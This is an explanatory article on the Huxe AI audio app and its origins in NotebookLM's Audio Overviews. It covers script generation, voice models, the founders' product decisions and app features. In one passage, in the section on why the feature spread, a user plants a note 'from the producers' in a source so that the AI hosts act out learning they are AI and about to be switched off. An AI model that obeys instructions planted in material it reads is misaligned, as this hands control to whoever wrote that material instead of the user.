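# Huxe: the personalized AI audio app from former NotebookLM developers, 2024 to 2026

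## NotebookLM and its Audio Overviews, 2023 to 2024

Huxe was a free app that turned a person's email, calendar and interests into spoken briefings and podcast-style conversations. AI wrote the scripts and supplied the voices. Raiza Martin, Jason Spielman and Stephen Hughes, who had all worked on Google's NotebookLM, founded the company in late 2024. They shut the app down in May 2026. That October, an agreement between Apple and the company became public through the Digital Markets Act, the European Union's law on large technology platforms.

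NotebookLM is a research tool that answers questions from documents its users supply. In September 2024, Google added Audio Overviews, a feature that turns those documents into a conversation between two AI hosts. Huxe later applied much the same format to information about a user's day.

### From Project Tailwind to NotebookLM

The project began in 2022 at Google Labs, Google's group for experimental AI products. Martin was then running AI Test Kitchen, which gave outsiders early access to a Google language model. In *How NotebookLM Was Made*, an October 2024 interview on the Latent Space podcast, she recalled sitting next to an engineer whose side project, Talk to Small Corpus, let people ask questions of a set of documents. Martin had gone to college while working full-time, and she immediately thought of a textbook she could talk to when she was tired after work. She took prototypes to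 college students, particularly adult learners, and they understood the idea before she explained it.

Google had also recruited Steven Johnson, a science and technology writer who had long wanted software to help him think. Martin watched him research a book and concluded that the job was to bring his way of working to everyone else. In *The inside story of building NotebookLM* (Gartenberg, 2025), Johnson recalled that four or five people built the first prototype part-time in six weeks.

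Google showed the tool at its I/O conference in May 2023 under the name Project Tailwind. In July, Google renamed it NotebookLM and opened it to a small group of users in the United States. At that point it could read only Google Docs. In December, *NotebookLM adds more than a dozen new features* (Johnson and Martin, 2023) announced that any adult in the country could use it and that Google had begun moving it to its Gemini Pro model. Google released it worldwide in the summer of 2024.

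Martin led the product and Spielman led its design. Spielman said the team had about ten people in *Google NotebookLM’s Raiza Martin and Jason Spielman*, an autumn 2024 episode of the investment firm Sequoia Capital's podcast. AI Engineer's *Raiza Martin*, a conference speaker's profile, lists Hughes as a fellow contributor to NotebookLM but gives no job title.

Usama Bin Shafqat, an engineer at Labs, told Latent Space that his group built the audio demonstration outside NotebookLM and did not at first expect it to become part of the product. The speech models came from Google DeepMind, the company's AI research laboratory. Martin and Spielman helped shape the format and had a larger role in deciding what users had to press and how much they could adjust. Descriptions of Huxe as the work of "the NotebookLM team" can therefore mislead, because the founders could take their product judgement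 with them when they left, but the models stayed at Google.

### Source grounding

Source grounding means giving a model text from the user's own files along with a question, and restricting its answer to that text. An ordinary chatbot draws on what it learned in training, and its user often cannot tell where a statement came from. In *Introducing NotebookLM*, Martin and Johnson (2023) described a source-grounded model as a personalised AI versed in the information relevant to the user.

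The early models could take in only a few thousand words at a time, so NotebookLM relied on retrieval, searching the documents for passages that matched the question and giving the model only those. Gemini 1.5, which Google introduced in 2024, could read far more at once, and NotebookLM improved with it. Johnson remembered a colleague, Simon Tokumine, telling him in the office kitchen that the notebook finally worked. A large notebook still would not fit in full, since it could hold 50 sources of up to 500,000 words each, or 25 million words.

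Grounding makes errors less likely but doesn't rule them out. A model can still misread a passage, merge two passages, or fill a gap from its training. Martin and Johnson wrote that grounding "does seem to reduce" the risk of invented answers, and they told users to check answers against the originals. To make this easy, NotebookLM attached citations to each written answer, with the relevant quotations. Much of the tool's reliability therefore depended on users being able to check its answers, but Audio Overviews come without citations.

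### Making an Audio Overview

Google demonstrated the audio feature at I/O in May 2024, and *NotebookLM now lets you listen to a conversation about your sources* (Wang, 2024) announced its release on 11 September. Users added at least one source, pressed "Generate" and waited, which took several minutes for a large notebook. The recordings lasted about ten minutes.

The documents go to Gemini as text or images. If the user uploads a recording, the software transcribes it first, and Martin conceded that this loses the speakers' emotion. Shafqat's group tested the system on obscure material, such as the minutes of the Mountain View city council, to find out how well it handled text few people would choose to read.

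The model is then instructed to pick out the most interesting things in the material and explain them with helpful metaphors, Johnson said in *Will AI Audio Replace Podcasts?*, a Scientific American podcast episode from December 2024. Asked how software could find anything interesting, he said that surprise is a gap between what one expects and what one gets, and that a language model has expectations of a sort, formed by its training data. The analogy is reasonable, but it does not explain how Gemini ranks one paragraph above another, and nobody at Google has offered a measurement.

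Johnson said on the *New York Times* podcast Hard Fork that the system generates an outline, revises it, writes a detailed script, criticises the script and then changes it in response (transcribed in *NotebookLM’s automatically generated podcasts are surprisingly effective*, Willison, 2024). Tokumine gave much the same account in a Google company podcast, *NotebookLM elevates your understanding of anything*, and added that the five minutes a user waits are spent on this writing and rewriting, with very little on the sound. Martin called the machinery between Gemini and the voice models Content Studio, and said it took "some editorial liberty" with the sources.

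Audio Overviews use two hosts. Martin's team also tried monologues, but people responded to dialogue, partly because they recognised it as a podcast. Shafqat's reason was more technical. When one persona questions another, the model in effect prompts itself and explains dense material a little at a time. Tokumine said that one host stands in for the listener and asks the questions while the other, the expert, guides. Each has a detailed persona, because without one the hosts defaulted to sounding like "the average model". Shafqat's group also learned that constant agreement is dull to listen to, so the scripts include differences of opinion and hold back information such as the outcome, which a Wikipedia article usually gives in its opening paragraph. This works in audio because a person who is driving cannot skim to the end.

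A late stage adds the disfluencies of ordinary talk, such as "ums", pauses, interruptions and murmurs of assent. The Latent Space hosts wrote in their introduction that the audio model produces these, not the script, but Shafqat said in the interview that it was "a bit of both", with the script marking where a laugh or a pause would make sense and the audio model producing it. Shafqat's account is more credible because he built the feature and because it fits Johnson's description of a separate scripting stage.

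The voice model, an AI system that turns a script into natural-sounding speech, comes last. Google's fullest technical account of it is *Pushing the frontiers of audio generation* (Borsos, Sharifi and Tagliasacchi, 30 October 2024). A codec, a program that compresses and restores audio, first learns to represent speech as a sequence of tokens, small units from which it can rebuild the sound. The model receives a script marked to show who speaks when and predicts the tokens one after another, much as a language model does with text. The codec then decodes the tokens into a waveform. Within each slice of time, the earliest tokens carry the speech sounds and intonation, and the last ones carry fine acoustic detail.

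The compression reduces audio to as little as 600 bits per second, compared with about 700,000 for one channel of a compact disc. Two minutes of dialogue still require more than 5,000 tokens, so Borsos and colleagues designed a version of the Transformer (the standard architecture of language models) to handle sequences of that length. They trained it on hundreds of thousands of hours of speech, then on a much smaller set of unscripted conversations between voice actors, including "umms" and "aahs", which taught it to switch reliably between speakers. It could produce two minutes of dialogue in under three seconds on a single chip. At that rate, a ten-minute programme needs about fifteen seconds of computing, which is consistent with Tokumine's remark about how the five minutes are spent. The output carries SynthID, Google's inaudible watermark for AI-generated audio.

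Some of what circulates about the system is guesswork. In September 2024 Willison suggested that SoundStorm, an earlier Google model that made 30-second dialogues, might explain why the hosts sounded so good. A month later Borsos and colleagues named SoundStorm as a step towards their newer model, so he was right about the model family. The wording of the prompt is much less certain. Users coaxed the hosts into talking about their instructions, and in one recording the hosts describe a long passage on the ideal listener, but a language model asked about its instructions may make something up. Shafqat said that his group had tried both a single model writing the whole conversation and separate prompts for each persona, but did not say which Google shipped. Borsos and colleagues did not explain how two-minute stretches become a ten-minute programme, though presumably the system generates several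 and joins them.

Google's staff said that for a long time they judged the results just by listening, and dropped whatever bored them. Later they used formal ratings, with scales that divided "entertaining" into several factors. Shafqat told Latent Space that the hosts shouldn't make things up or be insensitive, but he called being entertaining and engaging the "central tenet", which every other change had to preserve.

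### A worked example

Suppose a library puts up this notice, which is invented, like the rest of the example:

From 3 March, Elm Street Library will open at 10 a.m. instead of 9 on weekdays, and on Thursdays it will close at 8 p.m. instead of 5. The council expects to save about £14,000 a year in staff costs. In a survey of 212 members, 61 per cent said they could visit only after work. The Tuesday morning reading group will move to Thursdays at 6 p.m.

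A model picking out the interesting part would probably choose the apparent contradiction that a library can open later and suit its members better. It would also keep the 61 per cent, which explains the contradiction, and the money, which makes it more appealing.

The invented script might begin with one host saying, "So this library is going to open later, and that's actually great news." "Hang on," the other says, "later is good?" "Get this, sixty-one per cent of the members can only come after work." "Oh, wow. So nine in the morning was for..." "Basically nobody. It's like a restaurant that shuts before dinner." "And they save money on it?" "Fourteen thousand pounds a year."

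This is easier to follow and remember than the notice. The second host asks what a listener would ask, and the reason for the change comes before the timetable. The restaurant also helps, although it isn't in the source and no citation could support it.

The script's errors and omissions are easy to miss when listening. "Basically nobody" is false, because 39 per cent of those surveyed did not say they were confined to evenings, and a reading group was meeting on Tuesday mornings. The script presents a survey of 212 people as a fact about all the members, and a saving the council only expects as one it makes. It omits the starting date and the reading group's new time, which members would need in order to act. The critique stage might catch "basically nobody", but that is also the liveliest line in the script, so a system tuned above all to hold attention might keep it.

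### Why it spread

Sequoia's hosts called NotebookLM the breakout viral AI product of the year, and Martin said the scale of its success surprised her. Spielman attributed much of that success to the single button. He had talked his grandmother through it by phone and found there was nothing to explain. When users began asking for controls, Martin mocked some up but was disappointed, because people had liked pressing a button without knowing what would come out.

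What people uploaded also mattered. They gave the hosts their CVs, their diaries, a credit-card statement, a group chat they had not had time to read, and a spoof academic paper consisting of the word "chicken". Willison gave them his own website and got nearly eleven minutes of praise that, he wrote, made his "British toes curl". In one widely shared clip, the hosts discovered that they were AI and about to be switched off, after a user added a note written as if from the show's "producers". Clips like these spread for reasons that have little to do with research or study, and it is hard to say how much of the growth came from usefulness and how much from novelty. Martin was still waiting for more data in October 2024, but her early reading was that the audio brought people in and the other features kept them.

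Google's figures from this period cover NotebookLM as a whole better than they cover its audio. On 17 October 2024, *New in NotebookLM* (Spielman and King, 2024) announced that the product was losing its "Experimental" label and reported millions of users and more than 80,000 organisations. In December, the technology site Chrome Unboxed relayed that users had generated over 350 years' worth of audio in three months, which would be about 18 million recordings if each lasted ten minutes. The figure doesn't show how much of that audio people played, and many may have stopped listening after a minute.

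That autumn, Martin told Sequoia Capital that the recordings people shared were very personal, made for one listener about things no podcaster would ever cover, and that she had been experimenting with a spoken daily journal of her own. This is close to the idea behind Huxe. But when the Latent Space hosts asked her about making money, she said the business lay in the whole workspace of sources, tools and outputs: "maybe the audio by itself, not so much". Within about two months she had left Google with Spielman and Hughes, and the company they founded came to concentrate on audio.

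### Errors and tone

Google acknowledged the main weakness of Audio Overviews on launch day, when Wang warned that the hosts "sometimes introduce inaccuracies" and that their discussions were not comprehensive or objective views of a topic. *NotebookLM's Podcast Feature Is Not Ready for Prime Time* (2024), a post on the law blog Dorf on Law, criticized the feature but granted that it was already entertaining.

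Allison Parshall, an editor at Scientific American, tested Audio Overviews with a dense physics paper on nuclear clocks that had taken her days, and conversations with about four scientists, to understand. For roughly two-thirds of the recording, the hosts simplified heavily but got the broad strokes right, and their accuracy shocked her. Then they spent two minutes on what she called nonsense, including something they referred to as "Einstein stuff". One recording of one paper can't establish an error rate, but the voices sounded just as confident when the content was wrong, and only someone who already knew the subject would have noticed.

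Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington, had a different complaint after Parshall sent her a recording about one of her own papers. The hosts heavily emphasized the paper's small case study of Paresi-Haliti, a language of Brazil. Bender said this was not how she and her co-authors had framed the work. This kind of mistake is harder to fix than a wrong fact because it follows from the system's design. A system instructed to find the most interesting thing will sometimes give too much weight to a minor detail, though each sentence about it may be correct.

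Johnson did not dispute the point about accuracy. He told Scientific American that users who want the most factual answer should get it from NotebookLM in text, and that the audio is for something more entertaining and "a little bit looser". That is a fair answer for a product with a text panel beside the player, but it offers little help to the student Parshall imagined, who has skipped the reading and is listening on the drive to class.

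Martin called the format "pretty peppy" and agreed that the hosts would find a silver lining in a sad topic. Johnson said that the team had chosen this cheerful tone deliberately, with a great radio show in mind, as a good place to start. The October update let users change the tone by typing instructions before generating the audio. Johnson tried it out by getting the hosts to tear apart one of his own articles in the style of an insult comic. Some listeners also wanted fewer "ums", but Johnson insisted on keeping them. He said on the Google podcast that two voices talking without them sound like robots, and that the human ear rejects it.

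Rachel Feltman, who hosts the Scientific American podcast, objected because she felt that Google had lifted those mannerisms from existing shows. She and other women in podcasting receive angry letters about the same giggles, filler words and vocal fry. Borsos and colleagues say that voice actors supplied the conversations for the final round of training, but they do not identify the far larger body of speech used in earlier training. Asked about YouTube, a Google spokesperson said that the company's models "can be trained on some YouTube content" under its agreements with creators, but declined to say which agreements.

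In December 2024, Google added a way for listeners to interrupt the hosts and ask them questions (Johnson, 2024, *NotebookLM gets a new look, audio interactivity and a premium version*). Google renamed the product Gemini Notebook on 16 July 2026, when Woodward (2026), in *NotebookLM is now Gemini Notebook*, put its users at more than 30 million people and 600,000 organisations. Its Audio Overviews now come in four formats and over 80 languages, and Google's *Generate Audio Overview in Gemini Notebook* still warns about inaccuracies.

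## From Google to an audio app, December 2024 to June 2025

Martin announced on LinkedIn in early December 2024 that she, Spielman and Hughes were leaving Google to found a startup. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, had called NotebookLM "an incredibly popular product", as quoted in telecomlive's *Key leaders behind Google’s NotebookLM* (2024). In mid-December, Google added a Plus service for heavy users and businesses, according to heise online's *Google*.

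The founders did not disclose the company's name or product. According to Best of AI's *Key leaders behind Google’s viral NotebookLM are leaving* (2024), a summary of TechCrunch's report, they wanted to make a "user-first" AI product for everyday people, and Martin hinted that it would be for consumers. However, the first thing they built was for companies.

### Reasons for leaving

Martin described the departure as undramatic. In a podcast interview about seven months later, presented as condensed answers in O'Reilly's *Raiza Martin on Building AI Applications for Audio*, she called it a personal decision for all three of them. She said they had enjoyed taking NotebookLM from an idea to something so many people liked, could see AI taking off, and wanted to find out what a startup was like. In October 2025 she said on another podcast that they had left on good terms and that the story was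 less mysterious than people supposed, according to TWiT's *Intelligent Machines 839 transcript* (2025), which is AI-generated and may not be exact. Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist, later invested in the company, which fits her account.

These are reasons to join a startup in 2024, but they don't quite explain leaving "at the height of NotebookLM's success", as The Data Exchange's *From NotebookLM to Audio Companions* (2025) put it. While still at Google, Martin told Latent Space that she had almost quit the company each time she changed teams, and called herself a "very zero-to-one person", meaning someone who likes starting things. That may help explain her departure, since by December NotebookLM had millions of users and a business tier, and there was much less left to start. Martin did not give this as her reason, however, and there is little evidence of Spielman's and Hughes's reasons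 beyond her statement that the decision was personal.

### A chatbot for company data

The founders' first product was a chatbot that answered questions from a company's own records. The company would connect Salesforce and HubSpot (sales and customer data), Zendesk (support requests) and Slack (messaging). A sales manager might then have asked which customers with contracts up for renewal had complained to support that month, instead of searching two systems and comparing the results. The founders were also building dashboards on top of the chat to make the product "more proactive".

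The chatbot was close to what they had built at Google, but it used a company's databases instead of a student's readings. Martin told TWiT that it "went pretty viral on LinkedIn" and that companies got in touch wanting pilots. She said the attention turned the founders against it, because it made them ask "did we quit Google to build this exact shape and form" and whether they had jumped into something too quickly. They decided they had time to explore, dropped the chatbot and, before Huxe, tried "probably two more" ideas, which she did not describe.

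Martin's account, in which the founders walked away from eager customers, is flattering, and she gave it after the fact. She did not say how many companies had asked for pilots or whether any had offered to pay. Nico (2026), in *Turned Into A Feature*, an issue of a newsletter about failed startups, says without citing a source that the team moved to consumers because audio looked like the bigger opportunity. Martin's account is at least first-hand, and it fits her hint in December 2024 that the product would be for consumers. If the hint was sincere, the move to consumers returned the founders to their original plan.

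The dates of these changes are hard to establish. The founders left Google in December 2024 and their app was in Apple's App Store by June 2025, so the chatbot, the abandoned ideas and the first versions of Huxe all came within about six months.

Huxe got its name because Spielman wanted a four-letter word with an X that would rank well in search engines and had a .com address they could buy. Martin liked the name because Aldous Huxley is one of her favourite authors, though she tries not to mention him because people find the association dystopian.

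### The prototype that did everything

Martin showed an early version of Huxe in a conference talk, AI Engineer's *Everything is ugly, so go build something that isn't* (2025). The prototype combined chat, podcasts, news, and image and video generation. She had made the chat goofy so that it wouldn't feel like ChatGPT. She called it her dream product, until she began using it every day and noticed that she only used one part of it. The founders gave it to several hundred people, who also used only one part.

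Martin said the prototype had a touch of what she calls AI demo disease, meaning it looked cool but nobody was going to love it. A person who tries an app that does thirty things may never work out when to open it. Spotify probably does a lot, she said, but she opens it to play music.

Martin did not say which one thing people used, or whether the testers shared a favourite or each had their own. If each had their own, that would be a weak argument for audio. AI Engineer's profile of Martin says the founders concentrated on audio because users consistently preferred it, so audio was probably the shared favourite. If so, the testers' behaviour was the founders' best evidence for the decision, because these people were using Huxe itself. But Martin gave no figures beyond "several hundred", and testers who knew the founders from NotebookLM may already have wanted something like Audio Overviews.

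### Martin's case for audio

Martin told O'Reilly that Huxe began as an attempt to make something delightful, rather than to solve the kind of acute problem that product managers usually look for. To find a place for it, she and her colleagues pictured an average person waking up, checking their phone and travelling to work. She also thought about when she used TikTok, the short-video app, which was while standing in line. The founders chose to fill the commute, and personalised audio was one of the first things they made for it.

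She also argued that people use a product differently when it speaks. NotebookLM users who wanted audio had uploaded different sources from those who wanted text. On walks, she talked to ChatGPT's voice mode about her day, which was unlike anything she typed into it. She concluded that a company working on audio would discover uses that chat companies would miss, and that voice was still "largely untapped".

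Martin divided audio into passive and interactive formats. A passive programme plays on its own, and its makers have to decide what it is about and how far it can change, such as by getting shorter or responding to feedback. In an interactive programme, the listener can join the conversation and perhaps bring friends. Huxe was meant to start as passive audio and become interactive when the listener interrupted.

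Martin's experience with smart speakers, such as Amazon's Alexa devices and Google Home, was the reason for starting with passive listening. She had owned many of them and loved them, but she mostly used them as timers. She said this was because the technology wasn't ready for what people wanted to do, and because a speaker has no screen to show what it can do, so its owner has to guess. Better models deal with the first problem, since they can respond sensibly to almost any request, but they do less about the second, because the person must still think of something to ask. Jeff Jarvis, a journalism professor who co-hosts the TWiT podcast, told her that he used to stare at his Alexa and not know what to say.

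She found that ChatGPT's voice mode had the same limitation. The user has to take out the phone, choose a topic and start talking, and the conversation ends when the user stops. She said it was "only as good as what I bring to it". Huxe would instead have enough information about its listeners to prepare a programme before they opened the app. They could play it like a podcast or interrupt with a question.

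This is a good argument for people who have twenty spare minutes and nothing particular on their minds, but it is weaker for someone who already has a question. For example, Martin said that when a dog groomer asked her for proof of a rabies vaccination, she opened ChatGPT and spent eight minutes talking about rabies, a subject no morning briefing would have included.

### Evidence and bets

The founders based some of this on what they had seen at Google. Martin had watched people choose different material for audio, and the CVs, diaries and group chats they gave to NotebookLM's hosts show that many of them liked hearing about their own lives. She did not quantify the difference, though. Much of that material was also the sort of thing people try once and send to a friend, whereas a briefing has to be worth listening to every morning.

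NotebookLM also set a precedent for offering something before the user asks. Martin said in her AI Engineer talk that about 90 per cent of first queries in its early days were requests for a summary, though she did not say how many users she was counting or over what period. She saw these requests as a test, and people who got a bad summary did not return. The team then made NotebookLM summarise sources automatically, which gave new users something useful at once and showed them what the tool was for. A spoken briefing that is ready when the app opens extends this approach to people who have uploaded nothing.

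In the same talk, Martin explained that Audio Overviews delighted people because they knew which document they had supplied and had chosen to transform it, so the result felt like "equal parts me and the machine". Huxe's passive programmes required no upload, which took most of that choice away. Listeners would connect an inbox once, and from then on the software would select what they heard. By Martin's explanation, Huxe gave up part of what had made Audio Overviews work, and the founders were betting that relevance and convenience would make up for it.

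The founders were also betting that people would listen during their commute. Martin cited no data on when people listened to Audio Overviews, and her argument started from an imagined day and her own habits. She told TWiT that Huxe's earliest testers, regardless of who they were, used it first thing in the morning, often while brushing their teeth and instead of checking their phones. She called this the "number one insight" behind the app. The founders were therefore right that people had time when they could listen but not read, though much of it came before they left the house.

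Using email was a bigger risk. Martin said in October 2025 that the daily briefing's popularity had greatly surprised her, because listening to email was "such a weird paradigm" and she could not see why anybody would want to do it. NotebookLM's users chose documents they cared about, so their behavior could not have shown her whether people would listen to an inbox full of messages they hadn't chosen.

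The founders also hoped that passive listeners would start to talk back. By October Martin was reporting that most people only listened at first and interacted more the longer they used the app. But this describes only the people who stayed, who were probably the keenest to begin with. Many newcomers had asked her why there was a microphone button, and the team had renamed it several times. Like people with smart speakers, Huxe users did not know what they could ask for, even though the app had a screen. Because Huxe started with a programme, they had something to listen to until they found out.

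### Martin's test and the June release

Martin did not think she could learn much from usage figures at this stage because, she told O'Reilly, a new product attracts many people who are only trying it out. As a basic measure, she watched the rate at which new users managed to set up the app. Otherwise she listened to the people who raved about the product and the people who hated it, usually because it had not done something they expected. From both groups she learned how the product looked from outside.

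She cared less about whether Huxe was a hit than whether the market was ready for "something this weird". Her benchmark was NotebookLM, which students had understood as soon as they saw it. The do-everything prototype had failed this test, since she thought nobody was going to love it.

The method suits a company with a few hundred testers, because they can explain things a graph doesn't show. But it leaves out people with no strong feelings, who try an app for a week, find it pleasant and forget about it. They rarely write in, and they may well be the largest group for a free app meant to become a morning habit. Enthusiasm also doesn't show whether anyone would pay. Martin was deliberately putting that question off, and she told TWiT that charging too early would have deprived the company of the chance to learn what people wanted.

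Huxe reached its first users outside the test group in June 2025, but accounts differ on whether this was the public launch. Nico dates the public launch to 5 June, again without a source. AppGoblin's *Huxe*, a page from an app-store tracking service, also dates the iPhone app's first release to June, but doesn't give a day. AI Engineer's profile puts the public launch in September, when the company also announced its funding. TWiT's presenter, Leo Laporte, said on 1 October that the app had come out a couple of weeks before.

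The app most likely entered Apple's store in June as an early release, and the founders opened it to everyone in September. The June listing does not establish whether access was public or by invitation, because an app can be in the store while its makers still control who gets an account. The month is reasonably certain, but the only source for the exact date, 5 June, is Nico's newsletter.

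## How the app worked

Huxe opened by invitation in June 2025 and later to anyone with an iPhone or Android phone, according to Liberatore's article in the Italian newspaper Il Sole 24 Ore, *Huxe, how the app that generates an audio summary of the day works*. That would put the public launch in September.

Every feature of the app turned text into speech. The daily brief covered the user's day, the feed covered their interests, a DeepCast addressed a single question, and a live station covered a topic they wanted to follow. Listeners could interrupt to ask about what they were hearing.

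### Setting it up

A new user first connected a calendar and an email account. The app seems to have accepted only Google and Outlook accounts. Laporte, the TWiT presenter, uses a smaller email provider and couldn't connect his account, but he could still listen to stations, which didn't need an inbox.

The app then showed an editable list of topics, such as philosophy, cinema, technology news and personal growth. It could have used the inbox to suggest these, since users had already connected their email, but the founders did not say whether it did. It finally asked for permission to use the phone's location, which let it include local news and weather, and to send notifications, presumably to tell people that a programme was ready. A ZDNET reviewer completed the setup in under five minutes, according to Trend Hunter's *Morning Podcast Briefings*.

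### The daily brief

The main screen showed a greeting and a play button, which started a spoken summary of the day's appointments, the most important emails, the latest news and usually the weather. Martin said the app also tried to cover traffic. If an inbox contained newsletters, the summary covered their contents, which appealed to Paris Martineau, a TWiT co-host who subscribes to many newsletters but doesn't read them.

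In Huxe's App Store listing, the company described the brief as five minutes of audio, which is about 750 words at an ordinary speaking pace of 150 words a minute. A single long newsletter can be several times that long, so most of the work in making a brief was deciding what to leave out.

Listeners could follow along with either a transcript or a set of cards. According to the company's homepage text, which stayed up beneath the shutdown notice, the screen changed with the audio so that information appeared as the hosts mentioned it (Huxe, 2026). This helped because people easily forget an address or a departure time they have only heard. Judging from how the screen behaved, the software probably attached each card to a passage of the script and displayed it when playback reached that point.

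People could also speed up the audio, skip stories and pick the presenters from a long list of voices. Liberatore found that users could choose one or two presenters, but Martin told TWiT in October 2025 that programmes had two. The founders had tried larger groups and discovered that "almost nobody chose more than two". The option of a single presenter may have been added later, or Martin may have been describing the usual format.

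An undated version note in the App Store listing mentions support for CarPlay, Apple's system for using phone apps on a car's display. It also mentions linking an X account to the daily brief and selecting shared Google calendars. CarPlay was a natural addition to an app that began with an imagined commute, and shared calendars let the brief cover a family's appointments as well as one person's. The company must have added all three features before it withdrew the app from the store in May 2026.

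### The feed, DeepCasts and live stations

The feed offered users new audio about their interests without them having to ask for it. Martin told O'Reilly in mid-2025 that she thought about the feed in terms of relevance, because deciding what people should or shouldn't hear was always tricky. She also wanted listeners to be able to explain why they liked or disliked something. She was still working out how far the system should go against a person's preferences.

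Users started a DeepCast by asking a question. The company's examples included the history of Victorian architecture and why everyone was talking about a new social app. IoT For All, a technology newsletter, liked that users could ask how interest rates affect the housing market and listen to the answer while brushing their teeth. The company presented DeepCasts as an alternative to sorting through search results, so the app presumably ran the searches itself and passed the results to a language model.

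Live stations gave users the most control. A station could draw on web pages, RSS feeds (automatic lists of a site's new articles), X accounts, sections of the discussion site Reddit, or text the user uploaded. Users could also turn web search on or off. Martin said most people ignored these choices and just typed a description of the station they wanted.

Martin explained the process to TWiT by comparing it with doing the job by hand. For a station about AI token prices, a person would search for that day's prices, perhaps look up each company by name, compile the results and make a programme from them. She had such a station, called Tokenomics, because tokens were Huxe's main cost. A father had made a station about his child's school so that he would hear about events without checking his email.

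The company also supplied ready-made stations, including Big Tech Roundup and one on the X posts of Andrej Karpathy, an AI researcher. Martin said these were meant to give people ideas for making stations. Users shared their own in a group of more than 4,000 people on the chat service Discord, where Laporte found stations about virtual reality, cryptocurrency and news from a libertarian point of view.

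"Live" meant that the software kept making new programmes as material appeared. Martin did not say how much of a station it made separately for each listener. When Laporte played Big Tech Roundup, the hosts wished him good afternoon by name, so the software must have made at least that line for him, probably at about the time he pressed play. The rest could have been the same for everyone who chose the station, which would have saved a lot of money.

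Some people listened to Huxe several times a day for long periods because it kept them company while they worked. A station about a narrow subject could run out of new material for these listeners. Token prices, for example, may not change for a week. The company's App Store description promised that nothing would repeat, so the software needed a record of what each person had already heard, which Martin said it had.

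### Models and the context layer

Huxe used commercial APIs, which let its software send requests to other companies' models, instead of training its own voice models. Martin wouldn't tell TWiT which language models it used. She said that anyone who spent enough time with the models would find a use for "pretty much all the models out there", although people assumed that former Google employees would use only Google's.

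Switching to a different model took about a day, and the founders had done it many times, which suggests that little of the product depended on any one supplier. Voices took more effort, because some were better at news and others at sport or science, and the founders had to learn how to get a good performance from each.

The company built the software around the models, including the context layer, its store of information about each user. A language model doesn't retain information between requests. When a chatbot seems to remember last week's conversation, the surrounding software has saved something from it and included it in the new request. Huxe needed to do the same to avoid repeating a story or to take into account that a user had lost interest in football.

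Martin told O'Reilly that Huxe stored this context itself, and that the company tried to select the right information and send the model as little as possible. She cited privacy as a reason, but also said technical limits would prevent an app from sending everything anyway. A model can process only a limited amount at once, and each additional page adds cost and delay.

Martin did not list what the layer contained. It probably included chosen topics, listening history and feedback, since the features she described depended on them. It probably did not include emails and calendar entries, at least not in full, because she told TWiT that Huxe fetched them when needed and did not store them. For a programme about token prices, the software might have selected the names of the AI companies she bought from and the prices she had heard the day before, and left out her dentist's appointment.

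### From research to speech

Martin called the preparation of a programme "a multi step process that happens over a period of time", none of it visible to the user. Using Laporte as her example, she said the system took into account who he was, what he liked and what else he might like. It also researched the subject and wrote a script specifically for him. She thought many competing apps failed because their makers treated the job as research followed by production, and did not understand what it meant to write for "an audience of one".

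According to Martin, another step checked the material for factual errors, out-of-date information and sources that contradicted one another, and the programme would give several perspectives where they existed. She did not say whether this check happened before or after the script was written, or whether the same model did both the checking and the writing.

The Washington Post, which introduced AI-made personalised podcasts in 2025, has described its process in more detail. In OPB's *Questions of accuracy arise as Washington Post uses AI to create personalized podcasts* (2025), Kattleman, a representative of the newspaper, explained that one language model turns an article into a short script and a second checks the script for accuracy before a voice model reads it. Huxe probably followed a similar order, because correcting text is much cheaper than generating audio again. But the Post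 started from its own journalism, while Huxe often started from a web search, so any check also had to deal with sources that disagreed.

Huxe probably did much of this work before the listener opened the app. Martin wanted something to be ready on arrival, and several rounds of research and writing would take minutes. But the company also advertised real-time updates, and a briefing finished at five in the morning can't include a delay announced at seven. Huxe could have prepared the slow parts early and added the greeting, the weather and any last-minute changes at the end. This is a guess, though Laporte's greeting is consistent with it.

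### One morning, step by step

Suppose a user named Ana lives in Leeds and is flying to Lisbon today. She follows news about offshore wind and received 42 emails overnight. The steps in this example are inferred from what Martin said about the system.

| Item | What the app retrieves | What reaches the language model | What Ana hears |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flight | The calendar entry, then the flight's status from an outside service, which receives only the flight number and date | The destination, the old and new departure times, and the new arrival time of 3.30 p.m. | "Your Lisbon flight is running fifty minutes late, so it now leaves at half past twelve." |
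| Email | The 42 new messages | The text of a message from Rui, her host, and probably parts of the others | "Rui has moved the 4.30 meeting to the other office, and he needs you to bring the signed contract." |
| Offshore wind | Web search results, including an article about last year's auction | Passages from this week's articles, and a note that she heard about the auction yesterday | "Remember that auction? The results are out." |

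The flight lookup comes from Martin's interview with O'Reilly. Ben Lorica, the interviewer, pointed out that if Huxe told him about a delay, it must have contacted another service, which would then know about his trip. According to O'Reilly's edited summary, Martin replied that the app could look up the flight number without sharing anything personal. She was explaining her approach to building Huxe, so flight checks may not have been a regular part of the brief.

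This works because the number identifies the flight rather than the passenger. Perhaps 180 people are booked on Ana's flight, and their relatives may be checking it too. If the request comes from Huxe's servers, as it presumably would, the flight service can't tell that it concerns Ana. The app does have to find the number first. Martin's hypothetical calendar entry said only that Ben had a flight, so the app would have to get the number elsewhere, such as from a confirmation email.

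Nothing similar would work for Rui's message, because a language model can't summarise an email without reading it, and removing his name and the office address would remove what Ana needs to know. The app also had to pick his message out of the 42. Simple rules, such as favouring people Ana has replied to, could do some of this, but they wouldn't reliably distinguish an urgent request from a polite one. If Huxe used a language model for the selection, the model read at least part of every message, including the ones Ana never heard about.

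For the news item, the software needs a record of what Ana has already heard. Otherwise, the hosts would explain the auction again from the beginning. The recency check matters here too, because an article about last year's results looks much like one about this year's.

The most useful thing to tell Ana comes from combining rows of the table. Her plane lands an hour before a meeting that has just moved across the city, so she may be late. A model can notice this only if it receives the flight and the email together. If the software sends each item separately and includes as little as possible, Ana gets two accurate sentences and no warning. Sending less information protects her privacy but makes the brief less useful, and Martin did not explain how Huxe balanced the two.

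### Interrupting the hosts

Ana could press the microphone button, at one point labelled "Join", and ask whether she would still make the meeting. The company's own examples were mostly requests to explain something differently, give more technical detail or change the subject. Martin told TWiT that users most often interrupted to ask the hosts to go deeper. She also interrupted to narrow the discussion, telling her Tokenomics hosts that she only cared whether Anthropic had become cheaper.

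She did not describe what happened next inside the software. DeepLearning.AI's *What I've Learned Building Voice Applications* describes a common method, in which one model transcribes the speech, a language model writes an answer, and a voice model reads it aloud. If Huxe did this, it would have paused the programme, transcribed Ana's question and sent it to the language model with the last part of the script, so that the model could identify which meeting she meant. It would also have needed her arrival time and the new office's address. After the answer, the programme could resume where it had stopped or take a new direction.

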